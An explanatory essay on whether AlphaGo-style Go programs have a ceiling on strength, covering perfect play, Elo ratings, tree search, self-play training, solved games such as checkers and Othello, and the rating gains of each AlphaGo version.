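# Is there a limit to how strong AlphaGo-style game programs can become?

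## What is perfect play, and what would it mean to reach a limit?

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world. It combined tree search, which examines sequences of future moves before choosing one, with neural networks that had learned from past games which moves look promising and which side is likely to win. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from self-play, meaning games a program plays against itself, instead of human games, and became stronger than the original.

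Go is finite, so there is a best possible way to play, and programs cannot keep improving forever. It is much less clear whether a program can come close to perfect play with an affordable amount of computation, or how far the best human is from it. Both questions depend on what perfect play is and on what a rating can measure.

### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and Black starts. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Adjacent stones of one colour form a string, and a player captures an opponent's string by filling the last empty point next to it, which removes all its stones from the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Under Tromp and Taylor's compact rules, given in *The game of Go*, a player's score is the number of her stones on the board plus her territory, the empty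 points that only her stones enclose. Japanese players count territory and captured stones instead, with almost the same result. Moving first is an advantage, so White receives komi, a fixed number of points that usually includes a half, such as 5.5 or 7.5, to rule out ties. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places several handicap stones before White's first move.

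### Why every position has a value

Go is a two-player game that is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss) and has perfect information (both players see the whole position). It also involves no chance. For such a game, one can work out the result of best play by reasoning backward from the end to the beginning, which game theorists call backward induction.

In an invented three-move game, Black chooses A or B, White replies, and Black moves once more. The final score is the winning margin, counted as positive if Black wins and negative if White wins.

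| Black's first move | White's reply | Scores open to Black's last move | Black takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | +3 or −5 | +3 |
| A | D | +1 or −2 | +1 |
| B | E | +9 or +4 | +9 |
| B | F | −4 or −6 | −4 |

On the last move, Black takes the larger number. White can foresee this, so after A, White compares +3 with +1 and replies D, and after B, White compares +9 with −4 and replies F. Black can foresee these replies, so Black compares +1 with −4 and opens with A. The game value, meaning the result when both sides play perfectly, is a one-point win for Black. The same procedure gives a value to every position in the game, and a longer game only needs more steps.

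The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved the first theorem of this kind in 1913, using chess as his example. Textbooks often credit him with backward induction, but Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that he never used it. He assumed two players with strictly opposed interests, no chance moves and finitely many positions, and asked whether White can force a win. If not, White may still be able to put off defeat forever, which Zermelo counted as a draw. If White cannot do that either, Black can force a win. László Kalmár's cleaner statement, from 1928/29, is that every position is a win for one player, a win for the other, or a draw that both can hold. Some later authors took the theorem to mean that the first player cannot lose, but Schwalbe and Walker point out that it does not guarantee this.

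Zermelo's result establishes that a value exists, but it doesn't identify that value or give any moves. A game counts as solved once someone has proved its value, and 19×19 Go has not been solved.

Backward induction needs a last move to start from, and it is not obvious that Go has one, because captures empty points that can then be filled again. In the simplest case, called ko, Black captures a single stone and White could capture straight back, returning the board to its position two moves earlier. A ban on immediate recapture stops that cycle but not longer ones that run through several kos. The superko rule stops them all by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) represents each legal position as a dot and each move as an arrow, so that every game under superko corresponds to a path from the empty board that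 never visits a dot twice. Each point on the board has three possible states, so the number of dots is finite and every path must end. Passing cannot prolong the game indefinitely either, since two passes in a row end it. A 2×2 board has only 57 legal positions but allows 386,356,909,593 different games.

Under superko, which moves are legal depends on which positions came up earlier, so two identical boards with different histories can in principle have different values. The remedy is to assign a value to a position together with its history, rather than to the board alone. Kalmár had already defined such an object, which he called the "script game".

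According to the documentation of KataGo, an open-source Go program, the written Chinese rules appear to prescribe superko, but Chinese tournaments normally apply only the simple ko ban. Under Japanese-style rules, a long cycle can end the game with "no result". Backward induction can handle that outcome once someone assigns it a value for each side. Perfect play therefore depends on the particular set of rules, including komi. With a komi of 7.5, Black must finish at least eight points ahead on the board to win, and a position that wins under one komi can lose under another.

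### Perfect play and winning play

Perfect play never gives up the result that the rules guarantee against the best possible opponent. In the invented game, Black plays perfectly by opening with A and then choosing the better last move, which earns at least one point against any opponent. Suppose White answers A correctly with D but misses the refutation of B six times in ten because it is hard to see. Opening with B then gains Black 9 points when White misses the refutation and loses 4 when White finds it, for an average of +3.8, compared with +1 for A. A player who wants the largest average margin against this opponent should therefore open with B, even though a perfect player would never choose it.

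If only winning matters, A is still the better move, because it wins every time and B wins 60% of the time. But if White gets one point of komi, every score in the table drops by one, and the most Black can force is a draw, by playing A. B still loses to the refutation and still wins when White overlooks it. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, A averages 0.5 per game against this opponent and B averages 0.6. A player that chooses B therefore scores more than the perfect player, which draws every game, but it risks meeting an opponent who knows the refutation.

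Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch, drew the same distinction in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Eric Jang*. A perfect-information game has an equilibrium strategy that works against every opponent. Someone who knows that an opponent loves to attack can still do better by countering that habit.

The definition gives no guidance in a lost position, where every move preserves the game value because the result cannot get worse. White presumably starts a handicap game between strong players in such a position and has to win by provoking mistakes. One can refine the definition so that the perfect player also loses by as few points as possible, but a player who minimises the loss is not necessarily good at setting problems for the opponent. The number of handicap stones that a perfect player could give a human champion therefore depends on how that player chooses among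 equally perfect moves. A program that is good at predicting human mistakes might be able to give more stones than a perfect player that is not.

### What an Elo rating measures

Most claims about how strong a program is come as Elo ratings. The Elo system gives every player a number, and the difference d between two players' numbers predicts the expected score of the higher-rated player, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

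expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a difference of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. For 400 points it is 1/1.1, or 91%. At equal ratings the formula gives 50%.

Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 5,000 has no meaning without other ratings to compare it with. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) fixed the scale for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a rhombic board. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating to zero and measured other ratings as distances from perfect play. Full-board Go has no such reference opponent, so a rising Elo curve does not show how far a program remains from perfect play.

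Elo also assumes transitivity: if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A should beat C by a larger, predictable margin. Suppose that A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and C scores 75% against A. By symmetry all three get the same rating, so the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing. Rock-paper-scissors is purely non-transitive, and Jones calls Elo ratings there entirely uninformative. The problem is usually milder among game programs, but a single rating can still hide a specific weakness that only some opponents can exploit.

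Because perfect play is different from exploiting opponents' mistakes, a perfect player may not have the highest rating. In a game that ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, a perfect player that sets no traps may draw with many competent opponents, which lowers its rating. A flawed program that wins most of those games could be rated higher, provided that few of the rated opponents can exploit its flaws.

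### How an AlphaGo-style program chooses a move

Full backward induction on Go is far beyond any computer, so AlphaGo-style programs build a small part of the game tree and estimate the rest. Jang describes the difficulty as one of breadth and depth: there are too many moves to consider at each turn, and too many turns before anyone can count the score. The original AlphaGo used two neural networks to deal with these problems, and later versions use one. According to Silver and colleagues' *Science* paper on AlphaZero, the network takes a board position and produces a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each possible move, which guides the search. The value is a single number that estimates the outcome, which lets the search stop long before the end of the game.

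The search itself, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats a short cycle that programmers call a simulation. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree built so far. At every step it takes the move a with the highest total of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value that the search has found behind the move, P(a) is the policy's probability for it, N(a) counts how often the search has tried it, N counts the visits to the position as a whole, and c is a constant. When the walk arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it. The resulting value then travels back up the path and updates the average at every step, with the sign reversed at alternate levels because a good position for Black is a bad one for White. AlphaGo originally mixed this estimate with the result of one fast game that the policy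 played out to the end. Later versions dropped the playout.

Suppose, for example, that c is 1 and the search has visited the current position 100 times. One move has a policy probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.55 and 80 visits, so its total is 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.62. A second move has a probability of 0.1, an average value of 0.50 and only 4 visits, so its total is 0.50 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.70. The search tries the second move next, although its average value so far is lower, because it has had far fewer visits. A third move has a policy probability of only 0.001. Even with no visits its bonus is 0.01, and if untried moves start from a value of 0.5, the search may run thousands of simulations before it visits that move once. If that is the winning move, a program limited to a small number of simulations will miss it.

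After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. Jang gives 200 to 2,048 simulations per move as a typical range and believes that AlphaGo used tens of thousands per move against Lee Sedol. The search is guaranteed to converge on the best move only with an unlimited number of simulations. In that sense, the method has no ceiling below perfect play. With any finite number, its weaknesses come from branches it never examined and from errors in the network's value estimates.

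### How self-play trains the network

The search usually finds better moves than the policy would pick unaided, and self-play training uses the search results to improve the network. The program plays a whole game against itself, running a search at every turn. For each position, it stores how the search distributed its visits over the moves and who won the game, and uses these as training targets. According to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), AlphaGo Zero's update makes the policy more similar to the search's distribution and reduces the error between the predicted winner and the actual one. The improved network then plays the next round of games.

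Suppose the search uses 1,000 simulations per move. After training, the network alone can come close to the play that previously required those simulations, and another 1,000 simulations improve on that. Lost games are as useful for training as won ones, because the search proposes a better move at every turn regardless of the result. Training can start from random play, as it did for AlphaZero, or from human games, as it did for the first AlphaGo.

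However, progress isn't guaranteed at each step, because the search is only as good as the value estimates at the tips of its tree. Jang gives the example of programs that always resign once they are behind. Games played to the end gradually disappear from their training data, and the network loses its ability to evaluate late positions. The search then passes those errors up the tree and produces worse moves than the policy would without search. His remedy is to forbid resignation in about a tenth of the games.

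The "value" a network learns also differs from the game value. With a half-point komi and superko, every position in Go is a win for one side or the other, so the same side would win every game between perfect players from the empty board. A trained network gives the empty board a value near 50%, because each side won about half of its training games. That value reflects how often players of the program's own strength win from there, mistakes included.

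Self-play pushes a program towards perfect play rather than towards beating a particular opponent, because the opponent improves at the same rate and soon learns to counter any given trick. But it only does this for positions that come up in the games.

### Three senses of "limit"

The theoretical limit is the strength of perfect play. It is determined by the rules of the game, so faster hardware and better algorithms don't change it. We know that this limit exists for Go, but we know very little else about it.

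The practical limit is the greatest strength a given method can reach with computation someone could afford. It depends on both the training compute, which is used to produce the network and includes all its self-play games, and the search budget, which is the computation the program uses on each move of an actual game. The practical limit rises when chips become cheaper or someone finds a more efficient way to train. It could be just below perfect play or far below it, and a flattening rating curve is not enough to show which.

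The measurement limit is the point at which the available tests no longer separate stronger players from weaker ones. If a program wins 999 games out of 1,000 against the best available opponent, the Elo formula puts it about 1,200 points ahead. If it wins all 1,000, the formula gives no finite answer, and the result fits a lead of 1,200 points reasonably well and a lead of 2,400 even better. Testers can extend the scale by adding opponents of intermediate strength and summing the gaps between neighbours. But this assumes transitivity, and the total may overstate the lead that the strongest player would have over the weakest if they actually met.

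## Does the number of possible positions put perfect play out of reach?

The best-known argument that Go programs have room to keep improving comes from David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research at DeepMind. In *David Silver*, an April 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 and showed no sign of slowing down when its training stopped. He then made a falsifiable prediction that running the AlphaZero algorithm with more computation than DeepMind had in 2020 would produce a program that beat the old one 100–0. A still larger run a couple of years later would beat that program 100–0, and this would continue for at least the rest of his life. Fridman suggested that Go itself must set a ceiling. Silver agreed but considered it unreachable, because Go has about 10^170 positions and the universe has only about 10^80 atoms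 from which to build a computer.

Even if perfect play is out of reach, the prediction could be false, because programs could stall far below that level. To have an even chance of winning 100 games in a row, a player must win each game with a probability of about 99.3%, which is a lead of roughly 860 Elo points. A komi with a half point prevents ties, so one colour has a winning position from the start. In a match with alternating colours, the older program has that colour in 50 of the 100 games, and it must lose all 50 for the prediction to hold. The prediction would therefore fail once some program could occasionally win with that colour against its successor, which takes much less than perfect play. In chess, where most experts expect a draw with best play, the loser would have to make a decisive mistake in all 100 games.

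### What a full table would guarantee

Fridman also asked whether a program creates new errors when it fixes one. Silver said that it does, but that it still progresses towards the best possible play. He cited a mathematical result that self-improvement converges to minimax play, another name for perfect play, if the program has a table with a separate entry for every position.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose each entry in the table is a random guess about who wins, except that finished games have their true results. The program sweeps through the table repeatedly, resetting each entry to the best result the player to move can get from the positions one move later. This is a repeated form of backward induction. After one sweep, the entries one move from the end are correct, and after two sweeps, so are those two moves from the end. Once the number of sweeps equals the length of the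 longest game, the whole table is correct and stays that way. Self-play updates only the positions it visits, so the guarantee also requires the program to keep trying every move.

A neural network uses the same weights to estimate every position, so an adjustment that corrects one estimate can make another wrong. The result about tables, which have a separate entry for each position, doesn't cover this case, and whether self-play removes its own errors in practice has to be tested by experiment.

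Nobody can build a table of every legal Go position. The board's 361 points allow 3^361, or about 1.74×10^172, arrangements according to MathWorld. About 1.2% of these are legal, which is roughly 2.1×10^170 by Tromp and Farnebäck's exact count. A table with one entry per atom in the universe would be too small by a factor of 10^90, and treating rotated and mirrored boards as the same saves at most a factor of eight. Superko makes the table larger still, because a position can then need several entries for different histories. Working through the positions one by one without storing them is also infeasible. If every atom in the universe performed 10^15 operations a second for ten billion years, the total would be about 3×10^112 operations, far fewer than the number of legal positions.

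So the guarantee of perfect play applies to a machine that the counting argument rules out. For real programs, Silver's prediction is based on AlphaGo Zero's record of improvement, not on the convergence result.

### How much of the tree a proof needs

A full table would solve Go strongly, meaning it would give the value of every position that can arise. A weak solution needs only the value of the starting position and a strategy that secures it, and an ultra-weak solution needs only that value.

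A weak solution needs only a small part of the game tree. Suppose White has a forced win. A proof has to cover every move Black might make, but it needs only one good answer to each. If both players have b moves at every turn and the game lasts d turns, the full tree has b^d endings. The proof branches only at Black's turns, which are half the total, so it has about b^(d/2) endings. With 10 moves per turn and four turns, that is 100 endings instead of 10,000. Proving a draw takes two such trees, one for each player, to show that neither can be forced to lose. The two trees share one ending, so together they have 199.

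Alpha-beta search, the standard method of older chess programs, exploits this. A player who has found a move that guarantees the desired result does not need to look at the others (Computational Complexity blog, 2023). The figure b^(d/2) is the best case, in which the program always tries the right move first. If it tries moves in the worst possible order, alpha-beta saves nothing.

Common estimates for Go are 250 possible moves per turn and 150 turns per game. The full tree then has about 10^360 endings, of which alpha-beta search must examine about 10^180 in the best case. That is still more than the number of possible positions, because the tree counts a position once for every order of moves that reaches it. Halving the exponent is therefore not enough to make Go solvable. Solvers do better by storing and reusing results.

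### Checkers and Othello

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues proved that checkers, which has about 5×10^20 positions, is a draw with perfect play. They worked backward from the end of the game to compute the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forward from the start until every relevant line reached this database, which happens fairly soon because checkers players must capture when they can. The stored part of the proof has about 10^7 positions, each backed by a search of about 10^7 more, so the forward search examined around 10^14 positions, or one in five million of the game's positions. Solving 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings was enough to settle the result.

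Neither a database nor a search would have worked alone. A database for the whole game would take about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression. A pure alpha-beta search would visit about 10^21 positions, on assumptions that Schaeffer and colleagues call unreasonably optimistic. The project began in 1989, used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992, and stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard. It resumed in 2001, when the team took a month to recompute the eight-piece database that had originally taken seven years. In its final year, the project used an average of 50 computers.

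Othello is larger, with an estimated 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, announced that it too is a draw. He listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting symmetrical ones once, and had the Othello program Edax evaluate each for ten seconds, with more time for close cases. He then picked 2,587 of them whose predicted results, if correct, would make the starting position a draw. To prove those predictions, Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares by searching to the end of the game. By its own count, it searched about 1.5×10^18 positions in total. At the speed Takizawa gives, 12 million positions per second per core per gigahertz, that would take about 1,300 years on a single 3 GHz core, or sixteen months on a thousand.

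All 2,587 predictions were right. They are not a random sample, and some estimates further down the tree were wrong, so the program had to solve additional positions. Still, searches far smaller than the proof had already found the correct results at the top of the tree. Human experts had also expected a draw in both games long before anyone proved it.

These are proofs by computer, so how far to trust them depends on how well they have been checked. Schaeffer told the reporter Kenneth Chang that the checkers result is not a formal mathematical proof, because nobody can go through every calculation. Every few months the team found a miscopied bit and had to restart from that point. Others have independently verified parts of the computation.

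The Othello proof has had less scrutiny. In ernest's forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), John Kominek doubted whether Takizawa had switched off every shortcut in Edax that could skip relevant moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, inspected the modified code and approved it. He explained that the change affects only the shallow preparatory searches, and that Edax already disables its risky pruning in the final search that solves a position. This answers Kominek's specific worry but does not replicate the result. *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), an explainer in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, warned that nobody had peer-reviewed the paper or repeated the computation. No independent re-run seems to have followed. Takizawa notes that most of the work ran on memory with error correction, that a stray error would be very unlikely to change the final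 result, and that anyone can recompute doubtful positions with the published software.

Connect Four is a useful third case because its positions have been counted exactly. In *Semi-Strongly solved*, Takizawa (2024) measured how many of them a search examines to find a weak solution if it always tries the best move first.

| Game | Positions in the game | Positions examined | Examined, as a power of the total |
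|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5×10^12 | 9.6×10^7 | 0.63 |
| Checkers | 5×10^20 | about 10^14 | 0.68 |
| Othello | about 10^28 | 1.5×10^18 | 0.65 |

The last column gives the exponent that turns the second column into the third. A square root would give 0.5. If 19×19 Go followed the same pattern, a weak solution would examine between 10^107 and 10^116 positions, which no conceivable computer could do. Three games are weak evidence for this extrapolation, and the counts are not quite comparable because the Othello figure includes repeated visits to the same position. But the extrapolation suggests that search alone won't prove the value of 19×19 Go, even though a proof needs only a tiny part of the game tree.

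### Why the count is a poor guide to difficulty

Some games with more positions than there are atoms in the observable universe are easy to play perfectly. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With 57 heaps of up to 999 objects each, Nim has 10^171 positions, slightly more than Go. Yet anyone can play it perfectly with pencil and paper. The player writes the size of each heap in binary, one under the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, the player can win by making a move that leaves every count even. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd count, and taking two objects from the heap of 3 makes it even.

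Nim has a formula for perfect play, but no one knows of one for Go. Go-Moku, in which players try to get five stones in a row on a 15×15 board, has no such formula either, and its 225 points allow up to 3^225, or about 10^107, arrangements. Victor Allis and his colleagues still solved it in the 1990s as a win for the first player. They could do this because the attacker can make a series of threats that each leave the defender hardly any choice, which keeps the proof tree narrow. Schaeffer and colleagues accordingly distinguish the difficulty that comes from the size of the space from the difficulty of finding the right move. Go-Moku has a huge space, but finding the right move is relatively easy.

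Small Go boards are hard to solve even though they have relatively few positions. Erik van der Werf, Jaap van den Herik and Jos Uiterwijk solved 5×5 Go in 2002 with a program called MIGOS. Black opens in the centre and wins the entire board, by 25 points. Van der Werf and Mark Winands later extended the proofs to rectangular boards of up to 30 intersections. The 7×7 board has about 8×10^22 legal positions, far fewer than Othello. Its best-known result is a 2015 analysis by the Chinese professional Li Zhe, in which Black wins by nine points, but the analysis relies on expert judgement about which moves to consider rather than on an exhaustive search.

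One reason is that positions in Go can recur, and superko may make a stored result valid for only some histories of the game. In Othello, every move adds a disc, so no position can recur within a game, and a solver can store a result once and reuse it safely. Checkers has a milder version of Go's problem, because a repeated position can count as a draw, and the team had to develop a new algorithm to avoid recording false draws. Go also lacks the forced captures that quickly bring a checkers game into a database of known endings. The small boards therefore give no reason to think that Go's structure makes up for the size of the 19×19 game.

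### What the hardness theorems say

The hardness theorems for Go and chess, which people sometimes cite as evidence that perfect play is unattainable, concern generalised versions of the games, on boards of side n for every n. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, and John Michael Robson proved the same for Go with the simple ko rule in 1983. Any algorithm that correctly determines the winner in every position on every board size therefore needs, in the worst case, a running time that grows exponentially with some power of n. This does not depend on any unproved assumption, and it rules out a shortcut like the one for Nim that would work quickly on all board sizes. Robson's proof does not carry over to Go with the superko rule, whose exact difficulty is still unknown.

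The theorems describe how computing time grows as n increases, so they don't establish whether perfect play is feasible on a single board, such as 19×19, where n is fixed. A program with the value of every position built in would take a fixed amount of time to look one up, which complexity theory treats as a constant whether it is a second or longer than the age of the universe. Robson also proved in 1984 that generalised checkers is EXPTIME-complete, yet 8×8 checkers was solved in 2007.

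The proofs also concern only the worst case, meaning the hardest positions anyone could set up. They use elaborate positions whose outcome encodes another difficult computation, and play from the empty board may never lead to anything like them. In Hex, for instance, there is a short proof that the first player can force a win from the empty board at every size, although it is hard to decide who wins from an arbitrary position.

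### Strong play without a proof

A player can play perfectly without knowing the value of every position or being able to prove a result. It never meets positions that arise only after its own mistakes. By Takizawa's count, a perfect player of Othello on a 6×6 board that can take either colour needs the right answers in about 97 million positions. That is fewer than one in 46,000 of the game's reachable positions, which number more than 4.47 trillion. The count of reachable positions is incomplete because his computer ran out of storage with 25 discs on the board.

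Finding those answers took much more work than storing them. Certifying them required examining 43 billion positions, not counting the auxiliary searches that identified the best moves. The number of possible positions measures neither how much a perfect player must know nor how much work it takes to establish that knowledge. A list of this kind for 19×19 Go would still be far too long to store, because it would have to cover every possible move by the opponent at every other turn. A program would have to compress the answers into general knowledge.

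Go has regularities that let a program evaluate positions, to some extent, without examining each one. A group of stones with two separate enclosed empty points, called eyes, can't be captured as long as its owner leaves them open, whatever happens on the rest of the board. This fact helps to evaluate an astronomical number of positions. Corner sequences also recur from game to game. David Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over centuries, then replaced some with better ones. It learned these from a tiny fraction of all positions. A network with tens of millions of weights can estimate the value of any legal position, including those nobody has seen.

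A version of Silver's argument applies to networks. A network that fits into a billion bits has at most 2^(10^9) possible settings, while there are about 2^(10^170) ways to assign a winner to every position. Networks of this size can therefore represent almost none of these assignments. But the rules of Go determine the true assignment, so it is not arbitrary, and how closely a network of practical size can approximate it depends on how regular Go is. Nobody knows how regular Go is, and we cannot infer it from the number of positions. Search can also correct some of the network's errors.

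A program can also be nearly unbeatable without playing correctly in every position. Against a perfect opponent, every player loses from the losing side, so even another perfect player would score only 50% in a match with alternating colours. An imperfect program's score depends on how often it wins from the winning side. If it makes about 100 moves in a game and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the win away, it wins about 90% of those games. If the chance is one in a hundred, it wins about 37%. The actual error rate would depend on how difficult the opponent makes the game and on the size of the winning side's lead. If the komi leaves that side only half a point ahead, losing a single point is enough to lose the game.

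The counting argument proves that no machine will ever store a table of every 19×19 Go position, and together with the record of solved games it makes a proof by search look hopeless. But it sets no minimum error rate for a program that plays without a table or a proof. The figure of 10^170 positions is compatible with perfect play being far beyond today's programs or only a few hundred Elo points away.

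## How much strength did each version from AlphaGo to KataGo add?

Between October 2015 and October 2017, the published rating of DeepMind's best Go program rose by about 2,000 Elo points. Most of the figures come from three papers. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the first version, AlphaGo Fan. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero and rated it on the same scale as the earlier versions. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) described AlphaZero. In the table, GPUs are graphics processors and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

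| Version | Chips during play | Training | Elo | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | Several months | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | About a month | 4,858 | 60–0 against top professionals online |
| AlphaGo Zero, small network | 4 TPUs | 3 days | Graph only | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
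| AlphaGo Zero, large network | 4 TPUs | 40 days | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero | 4 TPUs | 13 days | Graph only | 61% against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui, first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games played on an internet server. A version with 8 GPUs won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and the full version with 176 GPUs won 77% of its games against that one, a lead of about 210 points. AlphaGo Lee had larger networks and learned to evaluate positions from games that AlphaGo played against itself. Master already had AlphaGo Zero's network design and training method, but it started from human games and kept some hand-written Go knowledge. It seems to have trained for about 33 days, based on a footnote in AlphaZero's preprint, Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *Mastering Chess and Shogi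 by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The footnote gives the training time of Master and Zero as 100 times what seems to be the eight hours AlphaZero needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee.

There were two versions of AlphaGo Zero, and the weaker one beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. Its network had 20 residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them), and it played 4.9 million games against itself. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and played the match after 72 hours, using a twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee. Each side had two hours per game plus overtime. The stronger version had 40 blocks and played 29 million training games over 40 days.

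The 100–0 score is a loose measure of the winner's lead, since a player only 600 points ahead would win 100 games in a row about one time in twenty. The 89–11 score gives a more precise estimate, a lead of about 360 points with a margin of error from roughly 250 to 470. The tournament ratings put the 40-day Zero 327 points ahead of Master, which corresponds to an expected score of 87%. This is consistent with the match result, although the tournament allowed five seconds per move and the match two hours per player.

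Most of that strength depends on search. When the 40-day network played its highest-probability move without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's.

AlphaZero came after AlphaGo Zero but was probably not the strongest version. It won 61% of its games against the AlphaGo Zero trained for 3 days, which is a lead of about 80 Elo points, but neither AlphaZero paper includes a match against the version trained for 40 days. AlphaGo Zero's training data had been multiplied by eight by rotating and reflecting the board. DeepMind left this Go-specific step out of AlphaZero because it wanted to show that one algorithm could learn chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games and found that independent training runs reached similar strength.

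### Did AlphaGo Zero's improvement slow down?

Whether David Silver was right that AlphaGo Zero showed no sign of slowing down depends on how one measures training. DeepMind published the learning curve only as a graph, without a table of values, but three dated ratings give its rough shape. The small network passed AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 after a day and a half. According to DeepMind, the large network matched Master's 4,858 after 21 days, and it finished at 5,185 after 40 days.

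The program's average gain fell from about 57 points a day between the first two dates to about 17 a day after that. Per doubling of training time, it gained roughly 290 points in the first period and 350 in the second. This difference means little, because the program used a smaller network at the first date, and smaller networks learn faster at the start. But there is no sign that a doubling added much less at the end than before.

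DeepMind's training settings may explain some of the slowdown in daily strength gains. The learning rate, which controls how far each batch of positions shifts the network's weights, dropped to a hundredth of its initial value after 600,000 batches. If the batches came at a steady pace, that was about eight days into the 40-day run. The network's size was also fixed, which can make strength level off far below perfect play.

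At 350 points per doubling of training, a program would need about five and a half times as much training to gain an 860-point lead, which would give it an even chance of winning 100 games in a row. A 40-day run is too short to show whether the rate would hold for that long. The curve also overstates progress because it comes mainly from games between successive versions of the same program.

### How many handicap stones separated the versions?

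In May 2017, Master played Ke Jie, then the top-ranked professional, at the Future of Go summit in Wuzhen. At the summit, Silver said that AlphaGo Fan could give four handicap stones to Zen and Crazy Stone, the best earlier programs. He said that AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee (both statements reported in Okun, 2017: *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*).

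The first of these figures is probably too low if it means the handicap needed to make a game even. In Silver and colleagues' 2016 tests, the 8-GPU version of AlphaGo gave its opponents four handicap stones and still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen.

Silver warned that these stones do not necessarily convert into human handicaps. Professionals at the summit suggested that this is because AlphaGo plays to win by any margin, so it makes slack moves when it is ahead. It had just beaten Ke Jie by only half a point. An AlphaGo that starts with three extra stones may therefore give its opponent many chances to catch up. A careful human might waste less of the head start, so a three-stone gap between programs might correspond to a smaller gap between Master and a human of AlphaGo Lee's strength.

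Each handicap stone also corresponded to more Elo as the programs improved. The three stones between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee correspond to 595 points, or about 200 each, and the three between AlphaGo Lee and Master to 1,119 points, or about 370 each. Inflated ratings could explain part of the increase. But stronger players are also more consistent, so the same advantage in points on the board decides more of their games. In *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines* (2020), a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, a player posting as Uberdude imagined a series of programs that each beat the last 100–0, even as the improvement shrank from 2 points on the board to 1.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8.

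Another poster, jlt, doubted that such a series could go on for long, because every mistake in Go loses a whole number of points. David Wu, the author of KataGo, who posts as lightvector, thought that players within a point of perfect play might still differ by a lot of Elo. In his model, players A, B, C and D lose an average of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points per game through many tiny inaccuracies. At the end of a game, the rules round the difference between the two players' losses to a half-point win for whoever lost less. If each player's total varies little from game to game, A beats B, B beats C and C beats D more than 90% of the time. Those three gaps add up to more than 1,100 Elo points, although A and D differ by only about a third of a point per game.

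Wu called the model stupid but said it was hard to rule out. A poster called moha objected that a player who loses an average of a tenth of a point per game must play many games perfectly and occasionally make a larger mistake, so results would vary much more than Wu assumed. If Wu is even partly right, programs close to perfect play could gain hundreds of Elo points without being able to give one more handicap stone.

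### Better methods or more computation?

Master was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee even though it ran on 4 TPUs rather than 48, so more computation per move does not explain the gain. Silver said in Wuzhen that Master needed a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation. Okun says Master ran on a single TPU, but four fits Silver's ratio better.

To measure how much the network's design contributed, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained four networks on the same two million self-play games and gave each AlphaGo Zero's search and five seconds per move. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual one added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added around another 600, partly because a single network runs faster and leaves time for more search. Together, the two changes added about as much as the gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master.

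DeepMind also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. This network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it after less than 24 hours of training.

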